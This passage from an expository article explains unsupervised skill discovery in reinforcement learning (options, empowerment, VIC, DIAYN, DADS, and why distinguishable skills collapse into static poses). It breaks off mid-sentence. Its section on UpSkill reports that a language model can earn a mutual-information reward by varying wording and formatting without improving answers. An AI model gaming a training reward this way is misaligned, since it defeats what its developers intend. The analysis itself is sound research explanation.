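# Unsupervised skill discovery as a replacement for hand-designed action abstractions

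## What a skill is and why agents are given them

Unsupervised skill discovery is a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns a set of multi-step behaviours, called skills, before anyone gives it a task. For example, a simulated robot moves around without being rewarded for completing any task, and learns skills that a later learning process can choose from. Engineers have traditionally designed skills such as "grasp" and "walk forward" by hand, and skill discovery aims to make that unnecessary.

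In reinforcement learning an agent interacts with an environment in discrete time steps. At each step it observes a state $s$, picks an action $a$, and receives from the environment a new state and a number, the reward. Its policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means adjusting the policy to raise the expected return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards:

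$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward received ten steps later counts for about 35% as much.

### Reach, grasp, lift

Suppose a robot arm is at a table with one object on it. The arm gets a reward of 1 when the object no longer rests on the table, and 0 until then. Its primitive actions, which the environment accepts one per time step, are sets of motor torques, sent perhaps twenty times a second. Learning from torques alone is slow, so the designer supplies three behaviours, "reach", "grasp" and "lift", and the agent chooses among those. A set of multi-step behaviours like this is called an action abstraction, whether it replaces the primitive actions or is added to them.

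*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives the usual formal account of such behaviours, which it calls options. An option consists of a set of states $\mathcal{I}$ where it may start, a policy $\pi$, and a termination condition $\beta(s)$, the probability that the option stops on arriving in state $s$. For "grasp", the start set might contain every state in which the open fingers surround the object. The policy closes the fingers, and $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 when the force sensors register a firm hold. To run the option, the agent draws a torque command from $\pi$, observes the new state $s$, and either stops, with probability $\beta(s)$, or draws again. The start set also saves work, because the engineer has to define the policy only for states where the option can run. In the paper's example of a mobile robot docking with its charger, a handcrafted policy need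 cover only the states in which the charger is in sight.

A single torque command also fits the definition, as an option that lasts exactly one step, so a decision-maker can choose among long and short behaviours in the same way. Sutton and colleagues also showed that any fixed set of options turns the original problem into a semi-Markov decision process, a decision problem whose actions take varying amounts of time. Mathematicians had already worked out how to plan and learn in such processes, so the standard algorithms carry over with options in place of actions.

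Work on skill discovery mostly uses a definition of a skill that is simpler than an option. It trains one policy with an extra input, $\pi(a|s,z)$, and the behaviour produced by each fixed value of the code $z$ is a skill. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) adds that a skill should change the state of the environment in a consistent way. The code can be an index, with $z=1$ for reaching and $z=2$ for grasping, or a vector of continuous numbers in which nearby values give similar motions. A skill in this sense has no start set or stopping rule. Researchers usually assume that it may start anywhere and runs for a fixed number of steps, which makes it a crude option.

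### What the menu buys

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, groups the benefits of hierarchy mainly under exploration, credit assignment and transfer.

The benefit for exploration is easiest to see with the arm. Random torques largely cancel out, so the hand stays near where it started, the object stays on the table, and the agent may go a very long time without a reward to learn from. An agent that picks at random among three options has only 27 possible sequences of length three, and one of them clears the table. The start sets improve the odds further, since the agent cannot choose "lift" when its hand is empty.

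Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier decisions produced a result. If clearing the table takes ten seconds, a torque-level agent has to spread credit for the reward over 200 decisions, while an agent using options spreads it over three. Transfer means reusing a skill in a different task, as when an agent uses "reach" both to press a button and to pick up a cup. Klissarov and colleagues also list interpretability as a benefit, because a person can follow and correct "grasp, then lift" but not a stream of joint forces.

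Sutton and colleagues measured how much options speed up planning in a small grid of four rooms connected by hallways. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and otherwise in one of the other three. They hand-built eight options, two per room, each of which walks the agent to one of the room's exits. They then planned a route to a goal by value iteration, which repeatedly sweeps through the cells and re-estimates how good each one is from the cells that the available choices lead to. With single moves, accurate estimates spread from the goal by one cell per sweep, and after two sweeps most cells still had their starting value of zero. With the hallway options, two sweeps gave accurate values everywhere and a complete optimal route. They note that this case was particularly favourable because the goal was a hallway that some of the options led to.

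### What the menu assumes

These benefits depend on the skills being able to produce the right solution. If the object on the table is a sheet of paper, the fingers cannot get around it, so "grasp" never starts and no ordering of the three options clears the table. An arm that controlled its torques directly could press down lightly and slide the paper over the edge. Klissarov and colleagues give a similar example of a ready-made door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door, which needs an unusual push and jiggle. Primitive actions can express an optimal policy for any such problem, but a fixed set of options may not. For example, hallway options alone are not enough to reach a goal in the middle of a room.

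Letting the agent choose torques as well as options restores the sliding solution in principle, but it also brings back the long blind search that the options were meant to avoid. Sutton and colleagues warn that adding multi-step options indiscriminately can increase the computation planning requires instead of reducing it. Klissarov and colleagues also cite earlier work in which badly matched options made exploration pathologically bad.

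A well-known principle in reinforcement learning is that the reward should specify what the agent should achieve, never how. A chess program should get its reward for winning. If its designer also rewards it for capturing pieces, it may learn to capture pieces even when that loses the game. The arm's reward follows this principle because it depends only on whether the object is on the table, not on how the arm grips or lifts it.

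A designer who gives the agent only "reach, grasp, lift" has still specified how the table gets cleared, but in the action set, where people checking the reward for mistakes will not look. The restriction is also hard to notice during training. Sutton and colleagues prove that when the models of the options are correct, planning attains the value it computes. But that value is only the best achievable with the options provided, so the predictions come true and the learning curve flattens as expected even when a better solution exists outside that set. Someone would have to train a second agent on torques to find out whether one exists.

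However, the three options also partly make up for a gap in the reward. Sweeping a cup off the edge earns the reward but breaks the cup. The options make this unlikely, though the designer may not have noticed that they do. Discarding them removes both the assumption about grasping and this accidental protection.

### Learning the skills instead

A designer can choose an agent's skills without writing their controllers by hand. Klissarov and colleagues describe a robot that acquires grasping by reinforcement learning. It gets an internal reward whenever it holds the object, trains a policy on that reward, and derives from it when the option should start and stop. The robot learns the finger movements, but something still has to decide that grasping deserves a reward. If the engineer decides, the design still relies on the engineer's assumption about the solution.

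Unsupervised skill discovery tries to dispense with that decision as well. Its recipe has two phases.

1. The agent interacts with the environment with no task reward. At the start of each episode a code $z$ comes up at random, and the agent follows $\pi(a|s,z)$ throughout. It receives an intrinsic reward, one computed from its own experience without reference to any task. In Eysenbach and colleagues' method, DIAYN, the reward is high when the states visited give away which skill is running.
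2. A task arrives with its own reward. A second policy, the controller, learns which skill to run for the next stretch of steps, and the skills take the place of "reach, grasp, lift". Alternatively the agent takes the one skill that happens to score best on the task and continues training it.

Eysenbach and colleagues argue that because the agent learned its skills without knowledge of the task, it can use them for many different tasks. They add that in many practical settings letting an agent act in its environment takes almost no resources, while judging whether it did well takes human time, so it makes sense to do most of the learning where no judgement is needed. They also point out that reward functions that elicit a desired behaviour are hard to write, which is a reason to want fewer of them.

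When Eysenbach and colleagues compare learning speeds on a task, they either leave out the training used in the first phase or treat it as shared among many tasks. Klissarov and colleagues describe a common pitfall in which discovering a hierarchy takes more experience and computation than solving the problem directly with an ordinary agent. For one task, then, discovering skills first may well be less efficient. The efficiency argument depends on reusing the skills, which is possible only if later tasks need them.

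Nothing in the first phase of training guarantees that the learned skills will be useful for a later task. The intrinsic reward is a proxy objective, a quantity the agent optimises because someone expects it to go along with what the designer wants. An engineer who supplies the skills "reach, grasp, lift" assumes that tasks will involve picking things up. A researcher who rewards distinguishable behaviour assumes that the distinguishable behaviours an agent learns will include useful ones. The second assumption is much more general, but it is also made before the task is known. It is harder to inspect too, whereas a person can read a list of three named skills and see that sliding is missing. Experiments can help determine whether learned skills remove the designer's assumptions or move them into the objective, by showing what agents trained on these objectives learn to do and whether it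 helps.

### Four quantities

The objectives use a little probability theory. In the examples below, the arm's state is the half of the table its hand is over, left or right, and logarithms are natural.

**State occupancy** is the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state:

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P_\pi(S_t = s)$$

Klissarov and colleagues write the same sum without the factor $1-\gamma$. That factor only makes the shares add up to one. Suppose the hand is over the left half at steps 0 and 1, then crosses to the right and stays there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the left half has occupancy $0.1 \times (1 + 0.9) = 0.19$ and the right half has 0.81.

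**Entropy** measures how uncertain a random variable is:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

If the arm runs one of two skills with equal probability, $H(Z) = \log 2 \approx 0.69$, the maximum for two skills. If it runs one of them 90% of the time, an observer can usually guess which one it will run, and the entropy falls to about 0.33.

**Mutual information** is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

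$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z|S)$$

The second term is the average uncertainty about the skill that remains after seeing the state. Suppose the two skills are equally likely. If one always keeps the hand on the left and the other always keeps it on the right, the hand's position identifies the skill, so $H(Z|S) = 0$ and $I(S;Z) = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. If each skill spends 80% of its time on its own side, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.50 and the mutual information drops to 0.19. If both skills divide their time between the sides in the same way, the mutual information is zero, even if their motor commands differ.

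**KL divergence** (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution $p$ departs from another, $q$:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal. It is not an ordinary distance, since swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value. If $p$ is the skill that spends 80% of its time on the left and 20% on the right, and $q$ is the even split that the two skills produce together, then $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = 0.8\log 1.6 + 0.2\log 0.4 \approx 0.19$, while the reverse direction gives 0.22. The first value matches the mutual information of 0.19 because $I(S;Z)$ is the average, over skills, of the KL divergence between the states one skill visits and the states all of them visit together.

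## Learning skills by making them distinguishable

The idea of rewarding an agent for skills that an observer can tell apart grew out of a search for one utility function that would suit any animal or robot. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv objected to engineers having to design and tweak utility functions case by case. They proposed that agents instead seek situations where they have a lot of control over what they perceive.

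They got there by asking what more specific goals have in common. Sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, money gives a person more opportunities, and Othello players do better on average when they have more legal moves. Counting the available actions is too crude, though, because different actions can have the same result. Turning a page with the left hand or the right leaves the same page showing. So Klyubin and colleagues measure how much information a sequence of $n$ actions can carry into the agent's own sensors $n$ steps later, and call the result empowerment:

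$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n})$$

Here $A^n$ is the sequence of actions, $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading at the end, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over action sequences. Suppose an arm has four action sequences and each reliably brings the hand to a different visible position. Its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If two of the four end in the same position, the empowerment drops to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, and it is zero if the motors are unplugged.

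Empowerment measures only the effects an agent can perceive, whether or not they are useful. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an animal in a world without light. If carrying sensors had some disadvantage, evolution for empowerment would remove the animal's eyes. But if the animal could produce a flash that its own eyes could see, evolution would keep both the eyes and the flash, even if flashing was useless.

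### Options that end in different places

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has in a situation, but the agent also needs behaviours that exercise that control. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC; Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) turned the measure into a way of learning options.

Earlier work computed empowerment over fixed sequences of actions, which an agent chooses in advance and carries out without observing the state along the way. Gregor and colleagues built a grid to show the problem with this approach. Its open square has a chequerboard pattern in which only left and right moves are safe on half the cells and only up and down moves are safe on the rest. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner from which it rarely escapes. Safe moves sometimes fail to move the agent, so one following a fixed sequence soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on. Empowerment measured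 over fixed sequences is therefore low in the open square and falls as the sequences get longer. It is highest in a narrow corridor attached to the square, so an agent maximising it would stay in the corridor. An agent whose options respond to the current state can cross the square safely, and in the experiment it learned to do so.

Gregor and colleagues measured the difference in a less contrived test, a noisy 25-by-25 grid of four rooms with behaviours 25 steps long. They exponentiated the mutual information to estimate how many states an agent could reliably reach. The estimate was about 5 states for agents using fixed action sequences and about 46 for agents that chose each action using what they observed along the way.

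In VIC the agent draws an option code $z$ in a starting state $s_0$, follows it until it terminates, and ends in a final state $s_f$. The objective is the mutual information between the two:

$$I(Z;S_f\,|\,s_0) = H(Z\,|\,s_0) - H(Z\,|\,S_f,s_0)$$

The first term is large when the agent has many options and uses them all. The second is small when the option can be inferred from the final state. For example, suppose one option always ends in state 1 and two others always end in state 2. The agent effectively has two options, so it does best to pick the first half the time and either of the others the rest of the time. The objective is then $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, compared with 0.64 if it chooses evenly among the three. VIC therefore learns how often to choose each option as well as what each one does.

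Computing the second term exactly would require knowing how often each option ends in each state. Gregor and colleagues instead train a model $q(z|s_0,s_f)$ to infer the option from its start and final states, and reward the agent at the end of the option with $\log q - \log p$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing that option. In a small, noisy gridworld with 30 options, each option learned to travel to its own patch of the grid.

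A second version of the algorithm replaces the code with the agent's own stream of action choices, which makes the inference model easier to train. Gregor and colleagues tested it on pictures of two handwritten digits, where the actions change which digits appear but the handwriting is random. The agent reached about 99.5 effective states out of the 100 digit pairs it could control, so the objective separates what the agent can influence from random variation. The first version, with explicit option codes, was much harder to use. It worked with linear models and a small number of options, but with neural networks it failed until the researchers trained the policy and the reward in alternation, holding one fixed while the other learned.

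### DIAYN's objective

DIAYN keeps VIC's inference model, now called a discriminator. VIC's model uses only the first and last states of an episode, as *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) points out, while DIAYN's uses every state, so the agent gets a reward at every step. Eysenbach and colleagues also draw skills uniformly throughout training, because VIC collapsed to a handful of skills when it learned how often to draw each one. Finally, they add terms that push each skill to act as randomly as it can.

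The full objective, with $S$ for the state, $A$ for the action and $Z$ for the skill, is

$$\mathcal{F} = I(S;Z) + H(A|S) - I(A;Z|S)$$

The first term is larger when states reveal more about the skill. The second is larger when the actions taken in each state are more varied, with all the skills pooled together. The third is the amount that an action reveals about the skill once the state is known. Eysenbach and colleagues subtract it because they want skills to differ in their effects. A robot arm can grip a cup with more or less force, but if the cup does not move, an outside observer cannot see the difference, so they do not want it to count.

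Both mutual information terms are differences of entropies, so they can be expanded:

$$\mathcal{F} = \big(H(Z) - H(Z|S)\big) + H(A|S) - \big(H(A|S) - H(A|S,Z)\big)$$

The two copies of $H(A|S)$ cancel, leaving

$$\mathcal{F} = H(Z) - H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)$$

The first term is constant because the skills are always equally likely. The second is the uncertainty about the skill after seeing the state, which training tries to reduce. The third is the randomness of each individual skill's actions, which training tries to increase. The last two goals conflict because a skill that acts randomly tends to wander into states that other skills also visit, where an observer cannot tell the skills apart. Eysenbach and colleagues argue that a skill can be both random and identifiable only if it operates far from the others, with room to wander.

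The term $-H(Z|S)$ equals the average of $\log p(z|s)$, where $p(z|s)$ is the true probability that skill $z$ is running given state $s$. The agent does not know that probability, so DIAYN trains a discriminator $q_\phi(z|s)$, a neural network with parameters $\phi$, to approximate it. The error this introduces is a KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(z|s)] = \mathbb{E}[\log q_\phi(z|s)] + \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(p(\cdot|s)\,\|\,q_\phi(\cdot|s))\big]$$

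KL divergence is never negative, so dropping it can only make the total smaller. That leaves a quantity the agent can compute and that never exceeds the real objective:

$$\mathcal{F} \geq H(A|S,Z) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\phi(z|s) - \log p(z)\big]$$

How close the bound is to the true mutual information depends on the discriminator. For the two arm skills from the previous section, which each spend 80% of their time on their own side of the table, the true mutual information is 0.19. An untrained discriminator that assigns each skill a probability of 0.5 everywhere gives an estimate of zero. As it learns to assign 0.8 to the likelier skill, the estimate rises to 0.19. An overconfident discriminator that assigns 0.99 gives a worse estimate than the untrained one, about −0.24.

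The bracketed part of the bound becomes the intrinsic reward at each step:

$$r_z(s) = \log q_\phi(z|s) - \log p(z)$$

With four equally likely skills, $p(z) = 0.25$, and the reward depends on the probability the discriminator assigns to the skill that is running. The rewards below are in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

| Probability for the running skill | Reward |
|---|---|
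| 0.05 | −1.61 |
| 0.25 (chance) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 1.39 |

With four skills, the maximum reward is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Raising the probability of the correct skill from chance to 0.5 adds 0.69 to the reward, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.11. With 50 skills, the maximum is $\log 50 \approx 3.9$. Subtracting $\log p(z)$ makes the reward zero at chance performance. Where episodes can end early, it also affects whether the agent gains by prolonging them.

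Later methods still start from this bound, among them *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025), which learns skills from reference motions.

### The training loop

Each round of DIAYN training goes as follows.

1. Run one randomly drawn skill $z$ for an episode of at most 1,000 steps.
2. Compute the reward at each step from the discriminator's probability for $z$ in the state reached.
3. Update the policy to raise the sum of these rewards plus a bonus for random actions. Eysenbach and colleagues use soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that already includes such a bonus, and found that a weight of 0.1 on it worked well.
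4. Update the discriminator to predict $z$ better from the states visited.

At first the skills behave almost identically, so the discriminator is near chance and the rewards are near zero. Suppose skill 2 drifts slightly left because of its random initial weights. The discriminator learns that states on the left are a little more likely under skill 2, so moving left earns skill 2 a small reward. Training strengthens the drift, which makes the skill easier to identify and increases the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the policy and the discriminator benefit from the same changes, unlike in adversarial methods, where two networks train against each other and training is often unstable. They report that changing the random seed made no noticeable difference to the skills.

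Although the reward is computed from one state at a time, the skills need not be distinguishable at every moment. In one test, the agent starts in a narrow hallway that opens into a large room. Every skill has to pass through the hallway, where the discriminator cannot tell them apart and the reward is about zero. But reinforcement learning maximises the sum of future rewards, so the agent learns skills that leave the hallway and spread out in the room.

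### The best possible skills in a gridworld

Eysenbach and colleagues worked out by hand a perfect pair of skills for an $N$-by-$N$ grid, assuming episodes long enough that the starting position stops mattering. One skill visits the cells in the top half evenly, and the other does the same in the bottom half. The cell then always identifies the skill, so $H(Z|S) = 0$ and the mutual information reaches its maximum, $\log 2$.

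Skills earn slightly less of the randomness bonus at the boundary, where each has to avoid stepping into the other's half. By their calculation, this puts the objective at most $\log 4 / (2N)$ below the optimum, about 0.07 nats in a 10-by-10 grid, and the gap shrinks as the grid grows. Skills therefore score better when the boundary between them is short. In a long, thin grid the best boundary runs across the width, and in two rooms joined by a doorway it falls at the doorway.

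A left/right split of a square grid does exactly as well as a top/bottom one, so Eysenbach and colleagues overstate their result when they call an even partition the unique optimum. Their proof also covers only two skills.

The doorway result resembles the hallway options that Sutton and colleagues built by hand, because both divide the world by room. Those options take the agent to an exit, while the ideal DIAYN skill roams evenly around its own room. A controller could use the DIAYN skill to get the agent into a room, but not to a particular place in it.

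### What emerged on simulated robots

Eysenbach and colleagues also trained DIAYN on three standard simulated bodies. Half-cheetah is a two-legged runner that moves only in a vertical plane, hopper is a single leg, and ant has four legs and can move in any direction across the floor.

Half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips, and fall over. Hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions, and dive. Ant learned to jump, rotate in place, flip onto its back, and walk in many kinds of curves, but none of its skills made it walk in a straight line.

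To see how varied its skills were, "Diversity Is All You Need" scored them after training on each body's usual benchmark reward, which is mostly for running forward. Some hopper skills scored at least 1,000 by hopping or standing for the whole episode, while others fell over immediately and scored under 100. Algorithms trained directly on the hopper reward typically reach 1,000 to 3,000. Half-cheetah skills that ran in place, flopped onto their nose or did backflips scored about −100. On ant, an untrained policy that does nothing scores close to 1,000 because the benchmark pays a bonus for staying upright, and no learned skill beat that score by running forward.

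The set therefore contains both running, which a designer would have wanted, and nose-flopping, which no designer would have included. The discovery reward favours both equally because both are easy to identify. The ant also learns to walk in curves because an arc is as easy to identify as the straight line that a person would have programmed first.

### Predicting the skill or predicting the state

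Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity can be written in two ways:

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z|S) = H(S) - H(S|Z)$$

Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, call the first the reverse form and the second the forward form, following Gregor and colleagues. VIC and DIAYN use the reverse form, which calls for a model $q(z|s)$ that predicts the skill from the state. The forward form calls for a model $q(s|z)$ that predicts the state from the skill, and its reward compares that prediction with the average over all the skills:

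$$r = \log q(s|z) - \log \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q(s|z_i)$$

With perfect models, the forward and reverse rewards are equal. Suppose there are four skills, and the current state has probability 0.36 under the running skill, while its probabilities under the other three sum to 0.04. The average over the four is 0.10, so the forward reward is $\log(0.36/0.10) \approx 1.28$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the running skill produced this state is $0.36/0.40 = 0.9$, so the reverse reward in the table above is $\log(0.9/0.25)$, which is also about 1.28.

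In practice the models are imperfect, and a state model is harder to learn than a discriminator. A discriminator only has to find some feature that separates the skills, whereas a state model has to account for the whole state, which for ant is a list of 111 numbers. When Campos and colleagues sorted the existing methods in 2020, seven used the reverse form and only DADS used the forward form. Newer contrastive methods also use the forward form, because it includes the state entropy $H(S)$ explicitly and they can increase it directly to improve exploration. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) gives this reason for its own choice.

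### DADS: skills with predictable consequences

A model that predicts states is also useful for planning, and Sharma, Gu and colleagues built DADS for that purpose (*Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, 2019). In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, so that it can try out plans in simulation. They note that such a model is hard to learn for a complicated body. Predicting every gait a four-legged robot might use, for example, is much harder than predicting one. DADS therefore looks for skills whose outcomes are easy to predict and learns a model of those.

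Their objective is the mutual information between the skill and the next state $s'$, given the current state $s$:

$$I(S';Z\,|\,S) = H(S'|S) - H(S'|S,Z)$$

The first term is large when different skills lead from the same state to different places. The second is small when each skill's next state is predictable. DADS learns a model called skill dynamics, $q_\phi(s'|s,z)$, and the same KL argument as before gives a lower bound and a reward:

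$$r_z(s,s') = \log \frac{q_\phi(s'|s,z)}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} q_\phi(s'|s,z_i)}$$

The $z_i$ are $L$ other skills drawn at random. The reward is high when the model gives this transition high probability under the running skill and low probability under the others. A skill that moves the agent in a different direction each time earns a low reward, because the model spreads its probability over many outcomes and gives little to the one that occurs.

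Conditioning on the current state also changes which skills count as different. Two skills that each freeze in a different corner of a room are easy to tell apart by position, so DIAYN rewards them. DADS compares what they would do from the same position, so if both would stay there, it rewards neither, provided its dynamics model generalises correctly to corners a skill has never visited. Campos and colleagues observe that when the state includes the body's position, DADS tends to find gaits that move in different directions.

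The average in the denominator should weight each skill by how likely it is to have reached state $s$, but Sharma and colleagues approximate this by drawing skills from the fixed starting distribution, as if every skill were equally likely to have reached $s$.

DADS handles a new task by planning with its learned skills, without training a controller. The planner proposes several sequences of skills, holding each skill for a number of steps, and uses skill dynamics to predict where each sequence would lead. It scores the predictions with the task's reward, runs the first skill of the best sequence, and plans again. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extended the method to physical robots.

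### The same objective in a language model

Shah, Yang and colleagues, including Eysenbach, applied the forward form to language models in *UpSkill* (2026). They address the problem that training a model to get the right answer on a single attempt tends to make its attempts alike, so a second or third adds little. They measure success over several attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

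In this setting the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The skill is a short prefix added to the prompt, "Strategy 1" to "Strategy 5". The model then trains on a reward that combines correctness, an optional penalty for drifting away from the original model, and a mutual information term. For an answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ to a prompt $x$, that term is

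$$r_{\text{MI}} = \sum_t \log \frac{p(y_t\,|\,x,z,y_{<t})}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z'=1}^{N} p(y_t\,|\,x,z',y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text written before token $t$. No discriminator is needed, because a language model already computes the probability of each token it writes. Shah and colleagues run the model under all five prefixes and take the average exactly.

They describe the sum as an estimate of the mutual information between strategy and answer, but it can be far larger. Suppose one strategy always writes the letter A and another always writes B. The first letter identifies the strategy, so the mutual information is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ however long the answer is. The sum adds 0.69 for every letter, so it reaches 6.9 after ten. This happens because the formula takes the same shortcut as DADS, treating both strategies as equally likely even after the earlier text has shown which one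 is running. A model can therefore keep collecting reward throughout an answer by using different wording for each strategy.

Shah and colleagues also prove that more mutual information means a larger improvement in pass@k, assuming that the strategies average out to the original model and that strategies which produce different text also have different chances of success. The second assumption matters more, because rewording an answer without changing its chance of being right doesn't improve pass@k. If two strategies each solve a problem half the time, trying both succeeds 75% of the time, the same as trying one of them twice. If one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, trying both succeeds 91% of the time, though their average success rate is still 50%.

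The clearest demonstration is a toy task in which a small model sees three digits and has to combine two of them into an expression that equals the third. Trained on correctness alone, the model scored 0.793 on both pass@1 and pass@5, because all five attempts were the same. With the mutual information term, pass@5 rose to 0.897 while pass@1 fell to 0.390. The strategies had specialised in different arithmetic operators, so most were wrong on any given problem but one of them was usually right. The gain depended on how good the model was to begin with. When Shah and colleagues started from a stronger version and added the penalty for drifting, the best results came without the mutual information term.

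They then fine-tuned three openly available language models on 2,000 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and tested them on 500 others. The table gives the change in pass@k, in percentage points, compared with the model before fine-tuning.

| Model | Correctness only | Correctness and mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | +3.8 | +7.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +5.2 | −9.8 |

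The mutual information term raised Llama's score by 0.8 points, or about four of the 500 questions. Shah and colleagues reported results only from training runs they judged successful, which for the mutual information runs meant that correctness improved and the mutual information reward rose well above zero. This selection probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat. The strongest evidence for the method is Qwen's 5.2-point improvement when trained on the mutual information term alone, without any correct answers to learn from. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, models trained with the term generally did no better than those trained without it, and Llama did substantially worse than before fine-tuning.

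Shah and colleagues noticed that the strategies tended to differ in formatting and paraphrase. To encourage differences in meaning, they tried a second reward based on comparing numerical representations of whole answers. The results were statistically insignificant or negative.

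## Why distinguishable skills can be static, redundant or incomplete

Simulated robots often meet a distinguishability objective as easily as the language models that reworded their answers, by standing nearly still in slightly different poses.

### Two centimetres and twenty metres

Suppose an arm has two equally likely skills and no noise. One puts the hand at a certain point on the table, and the other puts it 2 cm to the right. The final position identifies the skill, so the mutual information is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Under the same conditions, a wheeled robot with two skills that end 20 m apart gets the same value, because the formula contains probabilities but no distances. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) points out that mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation of the states, such as stretching the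 table a thousandfold.

Noise makes mutual information depend on the distance between skills, but usually only over short distances. If the hand's position varies with a standard deviation of 1 cm, two skills centred 2 cm apart have a mutual information of about 0.34 nats, since an observer often confuses them. At 6 cm apart, they have about 0.69 nats. Increasing the distance from 6 cm to 20 m adds less than 0.01 nats.

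Continuous skill codes have the same problem. The discriminator then outputs an estimate $\mu(s)$ of the code, and with the usual Gaussian model the reward is, up to a constant,

$$r_z(s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|z - \mu(s)\|^2$$

A skill scores well if the network can infer $z$ from the state. If code 1 bends a leg by one degree and code 2 bends it by two, the joint angle is enough to identify the code. Park, Choi and colleagues argue that poses like these are much easier to learn than walking. Since infinitely many sets of skills reach the maximum score, training tends to settle on one that is easy to find.

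Eysenbach and colleagues recognized part of this problem when they designed DIAYN. They wrote that a slight difference in states is enough to make two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully different. Their remedy was the bonus for random actions, which they tested at different sizes on a point moving around a box. With a small bonus, the skills travelled far in different directions but left much of the box unvisited. A larger bonus made them cover more of the box, but an even larger one made them hard to tell apart. On a legged robot, the bonus may help less, because random torques largely cancel out and a skill can collect the bonus while jittering around a fixed pose.

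### Why a correct discriminator discourages exploration

Suppose an agent has learned four poses and its discriminator identifies each with certainty. Every skill then receives the maximum reward, $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, at each step, so the agent cannot increase its reward by finding new states.

Leaving a region where it is already distinguishable can also reduce a skill's total reward. The discriminator has no data on states that no skill has visited. If it assigns all four skills equal probability there, the reward is zero, and a skill that spends ten steps crossing those states collects about 13.9 nats less than if it had stayed. It can't make up the difference, because the maximum reward after it arrives is again 1.39 nats per step. DIAYN's skills did cross an unrewarding hallway in the test described earlier, but the reward there was about zero from the start, so crossing it didn't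 reduce their total.

The size of this penalty depends on how the discriminator generalises. A classifier that has learned to associate the left side with skill 2 may stay confident further left, so moving further doesn't change the reward. It may also extrapolate badly. Park, Choi and colleagues used a version of DIAYN's discriminator to choose codes for a point that could travel at most 10 units along each axis in an episode, with goals up to 40 units away along each axis. These codes had an average length of 3.84, compared with about 1.25 for codes drawn in training. If a skill with a code of length 1.25 reached a place where the discriminator predicts a code of length 3.84, it would therefore score at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(3.84-1.25)^2 \approx 3.4$ below the maximum.

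### Robots that hold poses

Park, Choi and colleagues measured how much the state of simulated robots changed between the start and end of each episode, after rescaling every number in the state to a common range. On half-cheetah and ant, agents trained with DIAYN or DADS finished closer to their starting state than an agent acting at random.

They also plotted the ant's paths across the floor. The existing methods, apart from one that first trains a separate low-level policy to reach distant states, mostly learned static postures, even when the researchers raised the number of dimensions in the code from two to five. DIAYN and DADS travelled further when the researchers gave their discovery models only the ant's position on the floor. This works because it removes leg poses from the objective, but it also means a person has decided that the skills should be about moving around.

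In one test, a controller had to use half-cheetah's learned skills to jump over a row of hurdles, and it did worse with DIAYN and DADS skills trained for two million episodes than with skills trained for 500,000. Park, Choi and colleagues attribute this to the objective favouring predictable behaviour, which makes skills drift towards static poses as training goes on.

These results are hard to reconcile with the running, flipping and curved walking that Eysenbach and colleagues reported. Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. For example, DIAYN's original experiments used discrete skills and episodes of up to 1,000 steps, whereas the ant comparison used continuous codes and 200-step episodes. Park, Choi and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, LSD, although they tuned the discount factor and the randomness bonus for every method they ran.

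Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, found much the same in five environments, including two where a walking robot's only input is camera images. DIAYN explored little in any of the walking environments, and DADS explored little in those where they ran it. They too were introducing their own method. They attribute the poor exploration to mutual information being a KL divergence, which measures whether two behaviours differ but not by how much.

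### The Matthew effect

Skills can also fail because they stop getting practice. VIC adjusts how often it draws each skill, which would raise the objective if the skills were fixed. But the skills are still learning, so those drawn less often get less practice.

Eysenbach and colleagues derived the best probabilities for a given set of skills:

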